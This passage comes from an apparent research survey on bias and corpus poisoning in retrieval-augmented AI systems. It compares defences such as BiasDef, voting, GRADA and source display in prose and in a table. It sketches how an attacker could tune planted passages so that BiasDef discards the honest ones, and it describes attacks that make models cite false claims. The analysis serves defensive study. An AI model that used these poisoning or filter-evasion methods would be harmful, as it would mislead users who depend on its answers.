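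Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker who knows about BiasDef would have to choose between extreme passages, which the filter can easily separate from genuine ones, and moderate passages, which shift the answer less. To avoid this trade-off, the attacker would need to know the genuine passages in detail, which their threat model rules out. They didn't test this argument with an adaptive attacker. It is convincing when the attacker can't see the genuine passages, but many AI search tools cite their sources, so an attacker can often read those passages.

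Because BiasDef always discards the group closer to the question, such an attacker might not need to moderate the passages. Suppose the honest passages on car bans have similarities to the question between 0.80 and 0.90 and lean slightly in favour, and an attacker plants strongly opposed passages with similarities between 0.70 and 0.78. The sharpest change in stance could then fall at about 0.79, and BiasDef would discard the honest passages and keep the planted ones. This follows from the algorithm, but nobody has tested how often it would work.

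### Defences against attackers on an honest corpus

Voting protects whatever the majority of the retrieved documents support. Gong and colleagues left RobustRAG out of their tests because they believe that favouring the majority amplifies polarization. They didn't measure this, but a simple calculation supports them for questions with one short answer. If 60% of the relevant documents take one side and the system draws five at random, that side wins the vote with probability

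P(X ≥ 3) = Σ C(5, i) · 0.6ⁱ · 0.4⁵⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.68

where X is the number of documents on that side and i runs from 3 to 5. If 75% of the documents take one side, it wins about 90% of the time. A real retriever doesn't draw at random. It returns much the same five documents whenever somebody asks the same question, so the same side may win every time.

Voting also makes an honest error harder to correct. If the top five retrieved documents are all outdated studies of hydroxychloroquine, the clinic has to get three new trial reports into the top five before its assistant's answer changes, just as an attacker would need three planted documents.

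Outlier filters could do more harm, because they may remove the correction. GRADA, a reranker that Gong and colleagues tested, lowers the rank of documents that closely match the question but have little in common with the other results. It reduced DiscourseFlip's average stance shift by only 28%, because the planted documents read like ordinary ones. An honest dissenting article can fit GRADA's criteria for demotion better than those do. In the clinic's corpus, the first report of a large trial would closely match the question and disagree with almost all the other results. TrustRAG could make the same mistake, since a new finding may conflict with both the other retrieved documents and what the model learned in training.

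No one knows how many honest minority views these filters remove. Wu and Saxena count lost relevant pages, and other studies report lost accuracy, but neither measure shows which side the lost pages supported. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running each filter on a clean corpus with labelled stances, such as the one Yang and colleagues used, and comparing how often it removes documents from the larger and smaller sides.

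Access control does not correct bias in a corpus whose documents all came from authorised people, because it checks who adds a document and not the document's content. A rule that admitted only Wikipedia articles would have accepted every document in Zhao and colleagues' collection of biographies, most of which are about men. Strict control can preserve a slant if the few people allowed to upload documents share the same view. How often this happens in practice would have to be measured.

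### Letting the reader judge

A system can also show its sources and describe where they disagree. This doesn't require anyone to know whether a slant was planted. A reader who learns that all five sources date from the spring of 2020, or that one campaign group published them all, has a reason to doubt the answer.

There is little evidence for this. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the instruction to reflect disagreement reduced the slant by only 8 to 44% when the model still received the usual top five documents. An instruction can't supply arguments that are missing from the documents. Readers may not notice the problem, as most participants in the DiscourseFlip user study didn't. That study didn't test whether displaying the sources more clearly would have helped. Citations can also mislead. Guo's CiteShade attack made models attribute false claims to trusted documents.

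### The remedies compared

In the table, "measured" means somebody has tested the effect, even if only on a small scale. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Effect on inherited bias | Effect on planted documents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the corpus | Changes the slant of answers (measured) | Temporary, since the attacker can add more (inferred) | Removing documents loses knowledge, and equal numbers can be the wrong target |
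| Adjusting the embedder | Cancelled one bias at a time in six models (measured) | Could help an attacker on the side it favours (inferred) | Up to 9% lower retrieval score after political correction; needs redoing for each language model |
| Diversity reranking | Reduces repetition, but not necessarily slant (inferred) | MMR and SMART left 60–68% of the answer shift (measured) | 42–65% of relevant pages lost under attack |
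| Stance quota on retrieved documents | Should correct a lean if both sides are present (inferred) | Removed most of the slant, but no informed attacker tested it (measured) | Needs reliable labels; gives weak positions guaranteed places |
| Outlier filtering | Little help, and may remove honest minority views (inferred) | Strong against crude attacks, weaker against reworded ones; BiasDef removed 60–88% of an opinion shift (measured) | Genuine pages lost, about one in eight for BiasDef with no attack |
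| Voting | Keeps the majority's slant and can increase it (inferred) | Proven protection for some factual answers, if enough genuine documents agree | More model calls; poor results on questions that combine several documents |
| Provenance controls | No correction if the biased sources are trusted (inferred) | Partial recovery of accuracy when planted text has an untrusted label (measured) | Can exclude nearly all honest evidence from untrusted channels |
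| Showing sources and disagreement | May help readers notice a one-sided set of sources (inferred) | An instruction alone reduced slant by 8–44% (measured); the effect of showing sources is untested | Readers must do the checking, and citations can be wrong |
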